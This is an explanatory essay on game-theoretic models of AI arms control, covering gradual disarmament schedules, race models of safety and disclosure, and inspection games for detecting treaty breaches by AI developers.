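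In the prisoner's dilemma above, the theorem covers both mutual restraint, at 3 each, and a lopsided deal that gives one side 3.5 and the other 1.5. It does not determine which deal the two sides should choose, and they may bargain hard over it. Nobody disarming is also always an equilibrium. Deng and Conitzer think it is reasonable to expect players to choose a better equilibrium if somebody can identify one, but that seems optimistic for governments that distrust each other.

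They also show that full restraint can be out of reach when T, the prize for racing alone, is very large. Suppose T is 12 and the other payoffs stay the same. If both limits reached 50%, each player would expect 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither would go on to zero. The players can still reach 4 each by lowering their limits to about 73%, 63% and 58%, then ever more slowly towards 50%. This outcome is better than full restraint for the players, but not for anyone who fears what either of them might build.

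Planning is harder when players can give up only whole options. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a schedule exists for a particular outcome is NP-complete, even if the schedule is limited to three steps. A negotiator can check a proposed schedule quickly by computing one security level per step, but no known method finds a schedule quickly in every case. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, since a side with 30 options has about a billion ways to make its first cut.

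The result concerns the worst cases, however. If each side has only five or six items to give up, a computer can try every order. With a long list, failing to find a safe schedule does not prove that none exists. Partial cuts are easier to plan because each side can cut as far as possible without raising the other's security level above what the other side will get in the end.

### Giving up assets

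Countries usually disarm by giving up a weapon or a factory, and with it every strategy that needed it. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) rebuilt the model so that players give up resources rather than individual strategies. In the paper's example, each player has two resources, x and y. As an illustration, let x be a programme to train more powerful AI models, which adds 1 to its owner's payoff and subtracts 2 from the rival's. Let y be a prepared cyberattack on the rival's data centres, which adds nothing to its owner's payoff and also subtracts 2 from the rival's.

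Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to run their training programmes and leave the cyberattacks unused. Each gets 1 − 2 = −1. They can reach 0 each in three steps:

1. A closes its training programme but keeps the means to attack.
2. B gives up its programme and its means to attack.
3. A gives up its means to attack.

If B refuses at the second step, A can attack, and B's payoff is then at most 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it would get by following the schedule. If A gave up both assets at the start, B could keep its programme and be sure of a payoff of 1.

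A's threat is barely believable, and only because A loses nothing by attacking. If attacking lowered A's payoff by even 0.1, perhaps because other countries would respond with sanctions, A would prefer not to attack once B had refused. B would know this, and the schedule would fail. The 2018 paper handles this with a stricter version of the test, in which each player assumes that the other will not harm itself by using its resources. A negotiator should prefer the stricter version, because the original test lets players rely on threats they would not want to carry out.

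If the players have only their training programmes to give up, they can't do so in one step, for the same reason as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but they can take turns halving them. After A's first cut, A's payoff is −1.5 and B's is 0. After B's first cut, both payoffs are −0.5, and they move closer to 0 with each further round. Halving is also the fastest safe pace here, because if A cut any deeper, B could stop with a payoff above 0, which is more than it would get by continuing.

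Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for such divisible resources that covers any number of players. Getting ten times closer to the target adds a roughly fixed number of steps, but their upper bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of players, so it is nine times as high for six developers as for two.

In the two-player model, disarmament takes the fewest steps when each side keeps until last anything that can only hurt the other, such as the cyberattack. Of the assets that both benefit their owner and harm the rival, each side should first give up those that bring it the most benefit per unit of harm. This removes much of the owner's temptation to cheat but leaves most of its power to retaliate. An AI developer might therefore cut a profitable programme that hardly threatens its rival before it cuts a military one. Many people would want to cut the most dangerous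 systems first. They would have a good reason if those systems could cause an accident in the meantime, because the model counts only the harm that one player deliberately does to another.

### Cuts that nobody can take back

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) reaches much the same conclusions from a different starting point. In its model, two players choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. This helps because neither player can go back on what it has done, but it also weakens punishment. If a rival stops cooperating, a player can only refuse to take any further steps itself.

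The players must always have further steps they can refuse to take. They cannot move to full cooperation at once, because nothing would then be left to withhold and each would do better by letting the other move alone. For the same reason they never take a final step, so cooperation keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Lockwood and Thomas note that Thomas Schelling may have been the first to make the basic point, in 1960.

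This makes Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait look more reasonable. The wait may do little for safety, but a company that cannot be sure its rivals will follow can be expected to start with a small step. The rivals' response matters more than the length of the first wait.

Lockwood and Thomas calculate the fastest possible pace when every step costs and benefits the players at a constant rate. Each period, the remaining distance is multiplied by a fixed factor. This factor is the cost of a step to the player that takes it, divided by the product of its benefit to the other player and the weight both give to the next period. If the cost is 1, the benefit 3 and the weight 0.9, the factor is 0.37. This equals the lowest k in the coin example with δ at 10%, because a 10% chance that the next step never comes has the same effect as valuing that step 10% less.

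If the added benefit of each step shrinks smoothly as cooperation rises, the players stop short of full cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, full cooperation is 1 and the next period counts for 80% as much as the present one. The best the players can do is 0.4 in the first period, then 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, rising slowly towards 0.8. Near full cooperation, one more step by both sides brings them almost nothing, while a player still gains substantially by skipping its own step. More patient players get closer to 1.

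A result in a footnote may matter more for AI. It concerns the case where much of the benefit arrives only when the other side disarms completely. In the paper's example, complete disarmament would give each player 1.5, but even extremely patient players get only about 0.5 because neither ever takes the last step. If a small remaining programme were enough to build a catastrophic system, gradual and irreversible cuts would leave most of the danger in place. The two sides would need some other reason to take the last step, such as a penalty.

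### Disarmament in the laboratory

*Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) presents an arms race game as a research tool. Experimenters could add features such as inspections, or let players turn missiles into factories. The best evidence on slow disarmament comes from the same group's *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 1965), in which 64 pairs of male students played the game 55 times each for small sums of money.

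Each player began every game with 20 missiles and decided how many to convert into factories. Each conversion cost its owner 1 unit and gave the other player 2. If both players converted everything, each gained 20. If one converted everything and the other nothing, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40. Half the pairs played with plain poker chips instead of missiles, which made no difference to how many cooperated.

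Players decided in one move in the short version, while in the long version they had 20 moves and could turn over at most two pieces per move. Half the pairs played 15 long games and then 40 short ones, and the others played the short games first.

By the last five games, 26 pairs were disarming almost completely, 17 were hardly disarming, and 21 were in between. Pairs that had begun with the long games were clearly more likely to end up disarming.

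This supports going slowly, but it does not test the schedules above. Players could not see each other's moves until a long game was over, so neither could base its next cut on the other's last one. They also got all their missiles back for the next game. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave people time to rethink the conflict, but they admitted that boredom might explain the result, since a player who starts fully armed and has 20 chances to do something may well disarm.

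The early games are more informative about reciprocity. If both players converted at least half their missiles in the same early game even once, the pair was likely to end up disarming. When one player made a generous move and the other did not soon return it, lasting cooperation rarely followed. Personality mattered little, though there was some sign that pairs did better when both players tolerated ambiguity. One committed advocate of disarmament repeatedly betrayed his partner and explained afterwards that the chance of a large gain had been too tempting.

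Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, added the option of a surprise attack. Some players attacked first out of fear, even when the attack had virtually no chance of success. This result is a warning about schedules that protect a player by leaving it a weapon. In the mathematics, the reserve weapon deters cheating, but a frightened opponent may see it as a reason to strike. Players moved markedly towards disarmament when their opponent, a stooge of the experimenter, either copied their last move or followed a conciliatory strategy.

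### Chips, knowledge and the limits of the model

Both of Deng and Conitzer's papers assume that players see every cut and that nobody can reverse one, but neither assumption is safe for AI. The second paper leaves imperfect observation and re-arming to future research.

A developer that switches off a data centre can switch it on again, and one that sells its chips can buy or rent others. Destroying the chips is closer to what the model requires, though a rich company could still order replacements. A developer's remaining computing power may also grow during the schedule, for example if it installs faster chips.

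Reversible cuts have an advantage, though, if A can stop racing and still restart before B gains much from racing alone. B's security level is then close to R instead of T, so even a complete halt can pass the test in a prisoner's dilemma. Lockwood and Thomas make the same comparison and find that players who can withdraw their cooperation, and are patient enough, can cooperate fully from the start. Mismatched cuts are dangerous because if A destroys its chips while B only switches its own off, B can wait for A to finish and then resume. An agreement should therefore match cuts that take about equally long to undo.

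Knowledge is a different problem because a developer cannot give it up. It can delete a model, but its researchers still know how they trained it. In the coin example, suppose A's know-how means it can never go below 20%, while B can go down to zero. A ends with 3.2 and B with 2.4. Both get much more than the 1 they get from racing, so unequal knowledge need not prevent a deal, but B could reasonably ask for something in return. Know-how is also of limited use without chips, which is a good reason to cut chips first. The resource model leaves out this connection because it adds up the effects of each asset separately.

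Gradual cuts are also sensitive to errors in what each side sees. Guéron (2015) proved in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* that an arbitrarily small amount of smooth random error makes cooperation impossible in a game much like Lockwood and Thomas's.

Small steps also create a political difficulty. In Deng and Conitzer's equilibria, a player responds to even the slightest shortfall by ending the process and punishing the offender as hard as it can. *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) shows that if players cannot punish small breaches heavily, adding enough intermediate levels of cooperation can make full conflict the only equilibrium, however patient the players are. If a treaty limited data centres to 50% of their former power and a government found its rival's running at 52%, it would struggle to justify abandoning the treaty. The rival would know this and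 might exceed the limit by more.

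## Deciding how much rivals should know about each other's progress

Rivals can learn two things about each other: whether each is keeping to an agreed limit (compliance) and how good its models are (capability). An inspector can confirm that a developer has kept all its training within the limit and still not reveal how good its best model is. A score on a benchmark, or standard test, shows how good a model is but not whether the developer broke a limit to build it.

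The gradual cuts described above depend on evidence of compliance. In a race without a binding limit, there is nothing to comply with, and how much rivals should know about each other's capability depends on whether that knowledge makes them more or less careful.

### Two teams choosing how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

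A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. An enmity of 1 means that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster, while an enmity of 0 means that the team does not care who wins.

Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so if the maximum capability is 10, the more capable team wins most races. If the maximum is below 1, a team that takes no precautions can always beat a fully careful one.

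If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. To see why, suppose both choose the same safety level and one considers cutting its level by 0.01. The cut turns a loss into a win 0.5% of the time. A win is worth the chance that the team's AI works, which is its safety level and can't exceed 1, so the cut gains at most 0.005. But the team would have won half the time without the cut, and in those cases the cut makes disaster one percentage point more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team therefore gains by cutting. If the maximum capability were 1, a cut would change the winner twice as often, and both teams would lower their safety level to 0.5.

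If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9, and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team has little to lose by taking more risk, because it would seldom win otherwise. The winner's capability averages 1.33, its safety level averages 0.67, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5, for a payoff of nearly 0.5 instead of nothing. To stay in front, the leader has to keep cutting its own safety until it reaches 0.3, where the laggard cannot win even with no precautions. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 42%.

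The table gives the risk of disaster for these and other settings, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

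### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The averages combine cases where disclosure raises the risk with cases where it lowers it. Suppose the teams in the table's first row have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, both think they will probably win, and the winner runs a 5% risk. If they learn how close they are, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. The stronger team runs a 40% risk when it doesn't know its rival's capability, because it fears the rival is close, but takes full precautions when it can see that it is far ahead.

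With these settings, publishing both capabilities makes the race safer whenever the laggard is less than half as capable as the leader. That is true of half of all pairs, but the average harm in the other half is larger than the average benefit in this half.

A wider range of capabilities sharpens the contrast, as the row with a maximum of 10 shows. A private race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as the range widens, whereas a public race is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Lower enmity can reverse the ranking, as in the last row, because a team that would not greatly mind losing is less willing to take risks when it sees that it is behind.

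More teams usually mean more danger, except in a private race where skill matters a lot. In such a race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

Complete ignorance, the safest column, is not a realistic choice. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between keeping knowledge of their progress private and making it public.

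### How luck changes the answer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model's structure but lets the weaker performer win sometimes. Two states compete, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose two identical states are taking the same precautions and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if decisiveness is 1, to 65% if it is 6, and to 99% if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

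Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. For two states that know they are exactly equal and have an enmity of 1, the equilibrium safety level is 2 divided by the decisiveness. The safety level is therefore 0.5 when decisiveness is 4, 0.1 when decisiveness is 20, and zero when luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it above that. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and cutting safety gives a state less of an advantage. States that know they are close in capability see this and quickly take fewer risks with safety. In a private race, weak states keep taking those risks, and they win more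 often by luck.

Above 6, publishing raises the risk, though not necessarily by much. With the same settings and no element of luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give 49.5% in both cases. The 2013 result that openness is dangerous therefore depends on close rivals, strong enmity, and a contest in which a small advantage decides the outcome.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when progress is predictable and a new technology is a version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they worked fast and in secret. By this measure AI looks decisive at the end of 2026,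 since developers keep releasing new versions of similar models. But a company can know exactly when its next model will be ready and still lose the lead a month later. If the lead keeps changing hands and each leader profits only temporarily, the race is less decisive than the predictability of the research suggests.

Both models may also understate the danger by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, which fits AI better because companies that come second release their models anyway. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and the loser matters as much as the winner, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

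### What the historical cases support

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with earlier races. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public proof that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, hurried the American programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own.

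These cases show how leaders reasoned, but they are weak tests of the model. The United States was ahead in missiles but had been misled into thinking it was behind, whereas states in the model never bluff. Building too many missiles is also a different mistake from neglecting safety. Still, the missile case suggests that a boast nobody can check may be worse than silence, because it frightens a rival without revealing how far ahead or behind that rival is.

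A laggard that is truly far behind will not always act cautiously. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, the laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But a government that regards defeat as intolerable may gamble however far behind it is.

### When a developer chooses what to reveal

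In practice, a developer decides what to announce and its rivals ask why, but these models leave out both steps. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and start its own next training run sooner.

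In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are at an advanced stage, and a competitor gains by speeding up if it is at least 60% sure that a warning came from one of them. If competitors always sped up, most advanced laboratories would keep quiet, and warnings would come mainly from the others, which are not worth speeding up for. In equilibrium, competitors speed up after 61% of warnings, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 28%.

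Rewarding laboratories for public warnings can increase the risk of an accident. When a subsidy nearly doubles the private benefit of a warning, competitors speed up after every warning, and the overall risk ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings cuts the share of warnings that provoke a response from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, and the benefit depends on competitors not learning of the confidential reports.

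Two episodes from 2026 offer evidence that developers react to signs of a rival's progress, and the second is stronger. On 7 April Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders to patch their systems. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding points out that this programme had existed since February and that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In the second episode, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Official silence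 would not have prevented this effort, because rumours were enough to prompt it.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one.

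The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Fernández Domingos and Han also did not compare players who could see their opponent's position with players who could not, so the experiment cannot show that hiding progress would help. However, players were more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent had been safe, which is a reason to publish evidence of careful conduct.

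### When the same fact protects an agreement

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that this rules out dynamic coordination. When rivals can respond to each other over time, information about each other's capabilities may become useful as evidence of restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Both companies can keep pace with safety research as long as each sees the other doing the same, and race if one speeds up. In one version, each company sees only the AI systems its rival has deployed, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds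 up can then build a lead before the other reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint survives only if rivals learn of each other's progress soon enough. If the danger is low, no amount of openness makes restraint stable, and if it is high enough, restraint can survive any delay. Within the intermediate range, the longest tolerable delay can be sensitive to the level of danger. In an example with a constant rate of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising that rate from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest tolerable delay.

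Revealing an unreleased model's capability is therefore dangerous in a race without limits but necessary for checking an agreed limit. If A and B are racing without a limit, A's discovery that B is two months behind gives both a reason to cut corners. If they have agreed to move at the same pace, A can use the same discovery to confirm that B has not pulled ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR working inside a company, could shorten the delay. If the aim is only to enforce a limit, the evaluator can report whether each company is within it and keep the scores confidential.

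### What to publish and what to give only to inspectors

These models don't include benchmark scores or release dates, so applying them takes some judgement. A fact is risky to publish if it shows close rivals exactly how close they are or when they must act to win. It is safer to publish if rivals can already find it out, or if it shows that a developer is being careful.

| Fact | What a rival could do with it | Who should get it in a race without a limit |
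|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released models | Little that it could not do by testing the models itself | The public |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | See how close the race is and cut its own testing | Inspectors |
| Total computing power | Judge long-term strength, but not the present gap | The public, as broad totals |
| Computing power assigned to the next training run | Estimate the next model's capability and match it | Inspectors |
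| Planned training and release dates | Bring its own dates forward | Inspectors, until the release |
| A dangerous capability | Protect itself, but also infer progress | Defenders and inspectors first, then the public |
| Safety tests completed and time spent on them | See that it can be careful without losing ground | The public |

Training methods belong in neither group, because a rival can use them to catch up directly. In the illustrative scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), knowledge spreading from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

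The case for withholding the scores of unreleased models is strongest when companies are only a few weeks apart. It is weaker when one side greatly overestimates the other, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles. An inspector whom both sides trust could then reveal that the gap is large and nothing more, which might calm the side that feared it was behind. Models of the race also leave out customers and regulators, who have their own reasons to want information and whom secrecy harms even where it slows the race.

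Anyone who adopts such a policy should check whether it works. Each developer could give an evaluator its planned training dates, testing periods and division of computing power before any rival makes an announcement. If a developer then moves a training run to an earlier date, shortens its tests or shifts chips from safety work to training, the announcement may have caused it to speed up. Changes that were already planned don't count as evidence, nor do purely defensive steps such as giving security researchers more access. The evaluator would also need to check how developers react to confidential reports and rumours, since a developer that responds to those will not slow down merely because its rivals publish less.

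An evaluator who judged a subsidy only by the quality of the published warnings could miss a problem. In Ding's model, a subsidy can raise both the number of warnings and the share that provoke a response without changing the average progress of the laboratories that issue them.

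## Working out how often cheating must be caught

Inspectors only have to catch breaches often enough to make cheating a worse bet than complying, and how often that is depends on the payoffs.

Take the payoffs from the first table again: 5 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (C) and 1 for a mutual race (R). If A has a probability p of catching B's breach in time to race too, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T to B on average. Compliance is worth C, so it is at least as good when

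p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or one half, so in the earlier example catching one breach in four did not deter cheating, but catching three in four did.

A bigger prize raises the threshold, to 75% if T is 9 and to 90% if T is 21. A penalty lowers it. If T is 5 but a detected cheater also loses 4 through sanctions, the cheater's payoff falls to −3 and the threshold to 25%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) states the same rule in terms of the ratio of the gain from undetected cheating to the loss from detected cheating. A penalty that is large enough today may therefore be too small once a more powerful model is at stake.

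A detection probability high enough to deter a breakout may be too low to reliably stop one. In Gan's example, where C, T and R are 2.5, 3.2 and 1, the threshold for deterrence is 32%, so a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To hold that chance to 10%, inspectors would need a detection probability of 90%, whatever the payoffs. The 32% threshold is enough only if the rival has the payoffs that the negotiators assume and correctly judges its chance of being caught.

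### When the choice comes round again

Companies and governments face this choice repeatedly, which makes deterrence much easier. Suppose inspectors report at the end of each period, each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and any detected breach leads to a race for ever after. The cheater now keeps its 5 for the period of the breach, because the report comes too late to take it away. It gains T − C = 2 once. If inspectors catch it, it loses C − R = 2 in every later period, and those losses are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18 today. Compliance pays if 18p is at least 2, so p has to be at least one ninth, or about 11%. For any weight w on the next period, the rule is

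p ≥ ((1 − w)/w) × (T − C)/(C − R).

A developer that cheated in every period until somebody caught it would do no better, since it would run the same risk each time.

The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the weight. At a weight of 0.99, a 1% chance of detection is enough, while at 0.5 even certain detection only just deters cheating. The weight depends on patience and, as with gradual cuts, is also lower if the process might end early.

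The calculation also assumes that the rival can punish a breach in later periods. Suppose that a single undetected breakout wins the contest. The cheater then gets 5 in that period and every later one, which is worth 50, and its rival can no longer respond. Compliance is worth 30, and a detected breach is worth 14 (5 at once, then 1 in every later period). The threshold rises to 20/36, or 56%, which is slightly higher than in the one-shot game because the cheater keeps its first 5 even if inspectors catch it. The table adds two cases in which an undetected breach might or might not be decisive.

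| Chance that an undetected breach is decisive | Detection probability needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 56% |

Even a 10% chance of a decisive breach nearly doubles the requirement. An agreement on AI could start near the top of this table and move down as the models improve, so an inspection rate that was adequate when the parties signed could become too low even if no one changes their behaviour.

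A slow breakout gives inspectors more than one chance to catch it. If a secret training programme needs six months and inspectors have an 11% chance of finding it each month, they have about a 50% chance of finding it before it finishes. This assumes that each month's chance is independent of the others. Inspectors who miss a data centre in January because they do not know it exists will probably miss it in June for the same reason.

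### Why inspectors should be hard to predict

These thresholds specify how likely detection has to be, but not when to inspect. Dresher (1962) studied the timing of inspections for RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. A country can choose when to cheat, whereas faults in ordinary quality control occur by chance.

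*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes this as probably the first true inspection game in the open literature. The smallest version has two periods, and the inspector can visit in only one of them. The other side can violate the treaty once. It gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a violation while the inspector is there, and 0 for complying throughout. It sees whether the inspector came in the first period.

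If the inspector always comes in the first period, the violator waits and cheats safely in the second. If the inspector always saves the visit, the violator cheats at once. So the inspector has to randomise. Let x be the probability of a visit in the first period:

- Cheating at once is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x.
- Waiting is worth x. If the inspector has used up the visit, the violator cheats and gets 1. If not, the inspector is certain to come in the second period, so the violator complies and gets 0.

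The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives x = 1/3 and makes either plan worth 1/3 to the violator. In equilibrium, the violator cheats at once with probability 1/3. This leads to an undetected violation four times in nine, a detected violation once in nine, and compliance four times in nine.

The violator gains here from watching the inspector. If the violator could not tell whether the first visit had happened, the inspector could toss a fair coin to decide when to visit, and the violator would gain nothing on average by cheating in either period.

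Avenhaus describes the same problem on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. The number of checks was close to what the theory gives for the city's fares and fines. Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

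In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel solves Dresher's game for any number of periods, any number of visits, and any penalty. The table applies his formula to a year of twelve monthly periods, with compliance worth 0 and an undetected violation worth 1.

| Visits per year | Value of cheating if the penalty is 1 | Value of cheating if the penalty is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
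| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |

Under a fixed quota of inspections, cheating always retains some value because the violator can count the visits and act once they have run out. A treaty can avoid this by choosing inspections at random instead. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the inspector draws lots each month, with a 1 in 11 chance of a visit. The expected value of a violation in any month is then (10/11 × 1) − (1/11 × 10) = 0. This takes only 1.1 visits a year on average, whereas a quota of one visit would leave the violator with an expected gain of 0.50.

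The inspector can reveal the odds of a visit. Von Stengel, following work by Michael Maschler, shows that an inspector who credibly commits to a random schedule can get the other side to comply for as long as any visits remain. In the two-period game, such a commitment would cut the frequency of violations from five ninths to one third, and all the remaining violations would come after the inspector had used the only visit.

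All these games assume that an inspector can find a violation only by being there while it happens. This assumption fits a smuggler crossing a strait at night, but it is too pessimistic for a violation that leaves lasting evidence. Whether secret AI work leaves such evidence depends on what inspectors can examine.

### Finding out soon enough

An inspection that is certain to find a breach may still come too late. Avenhaus studies a case in which a thorough inspection at the end of the year is sure to detect any breach, but the cheater's gain grows steadily until then. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. Adding one in the middle of the year halves the penalty needed, because no breach can then last more than six months before an inspection.

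Secrecy lowers the penalty needed here too. If the cheater cannot tell whether the visit has already happened, and the inspector picks the date at random with the right probabilities, a penalty worth 37% of a year's gain is enough. These figures assume that the mid-year visit never misses a breach. If it misses half of all breaches, the penalty needed rises to 67% of a year's gain if the cheater can observe the visit and 61% if it cannot.

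The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets explicit deadlines for detecting diversion. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the agency allows itself only a week for plutonium in metal form but a full year for low-enriched uranium, because the deadline depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. An inspector with the same detection rate for both materials would therefore provide much less protection against the misuse of plutonium. For AI, the deadline would be the time a cheater needs to reach a decisive lead. That time may shrink during an agreement.

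### When inspectors have their own incentives

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, models countries that detect cheating imperfectly and have no outside authority to enforce their agreement. One of his paradoxical results is that countries use a better verification technology less often. A simple example shows how this could happen. If deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection in each period, a method that catches 60% of breaches when in use must be used 83% of the time, while one that catches 90% must be used only 56% of the time. Infrequent inspections may therefore reflect good technology rather than neglect.

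They may also be a sign that inspectors have lost interest. In Avenhaus's model of the Munich trains, the transport authority checks just often enough to make passengers indifferent between buying a ticket and dodging the fare. The share who dodge, however, depends on what a check costs the authority relative to the fine. If a check costs 1 and the fine is 60, one passenger in 60 dodges. If fewer did, checking would lose money, and the authority would check less often until dodging paid again.

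Something similar can happen to a treaty. When everybody complies, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, so a finance ministry has a good argument for cutting inspections. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit in advance, as in von Stengel's game. A negotiator could do this by writing the inspection rate and its funding into the agreement, so that neither depends on a yearly judgement about whether cheating seems likely.

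### What an alarm is worth

The calculations so far have only allowed for inspectors missing a breach, but inspectors can also accuse an honest developer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer is cheating, and that a test detects 90% of cheaters but also raises an alarm for 10% of honest developers. Among 1,000 such developers, 50 would be cheating, and 45 of them would set off the alarm. So would 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, would be correct.

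A second, independent and equally accurate test would leave about 40 cheaters and 10 honest developers under suspicion, so 81% of the remaining accusations would be correct. But the two tests together would catch only 81% of cheaters, compared with 90% for one test. The second test adds little if both rely on the same faulty sensor or ambiguous record.

As in the first example, false alarms make honesty less rewarding. If 10% of honest developers set off an alarm and end up in a mutual race as a result, the threshold in the one-shot game rises from 50% to 55%. Inspectors can usually reduce false alarms only by making a test less sensitive, and Avenhaus assumes that a test with no false alarms detects nothing. He advises accepting just enough false alarms to make compliance the better choice, and announcing that level beforehand.

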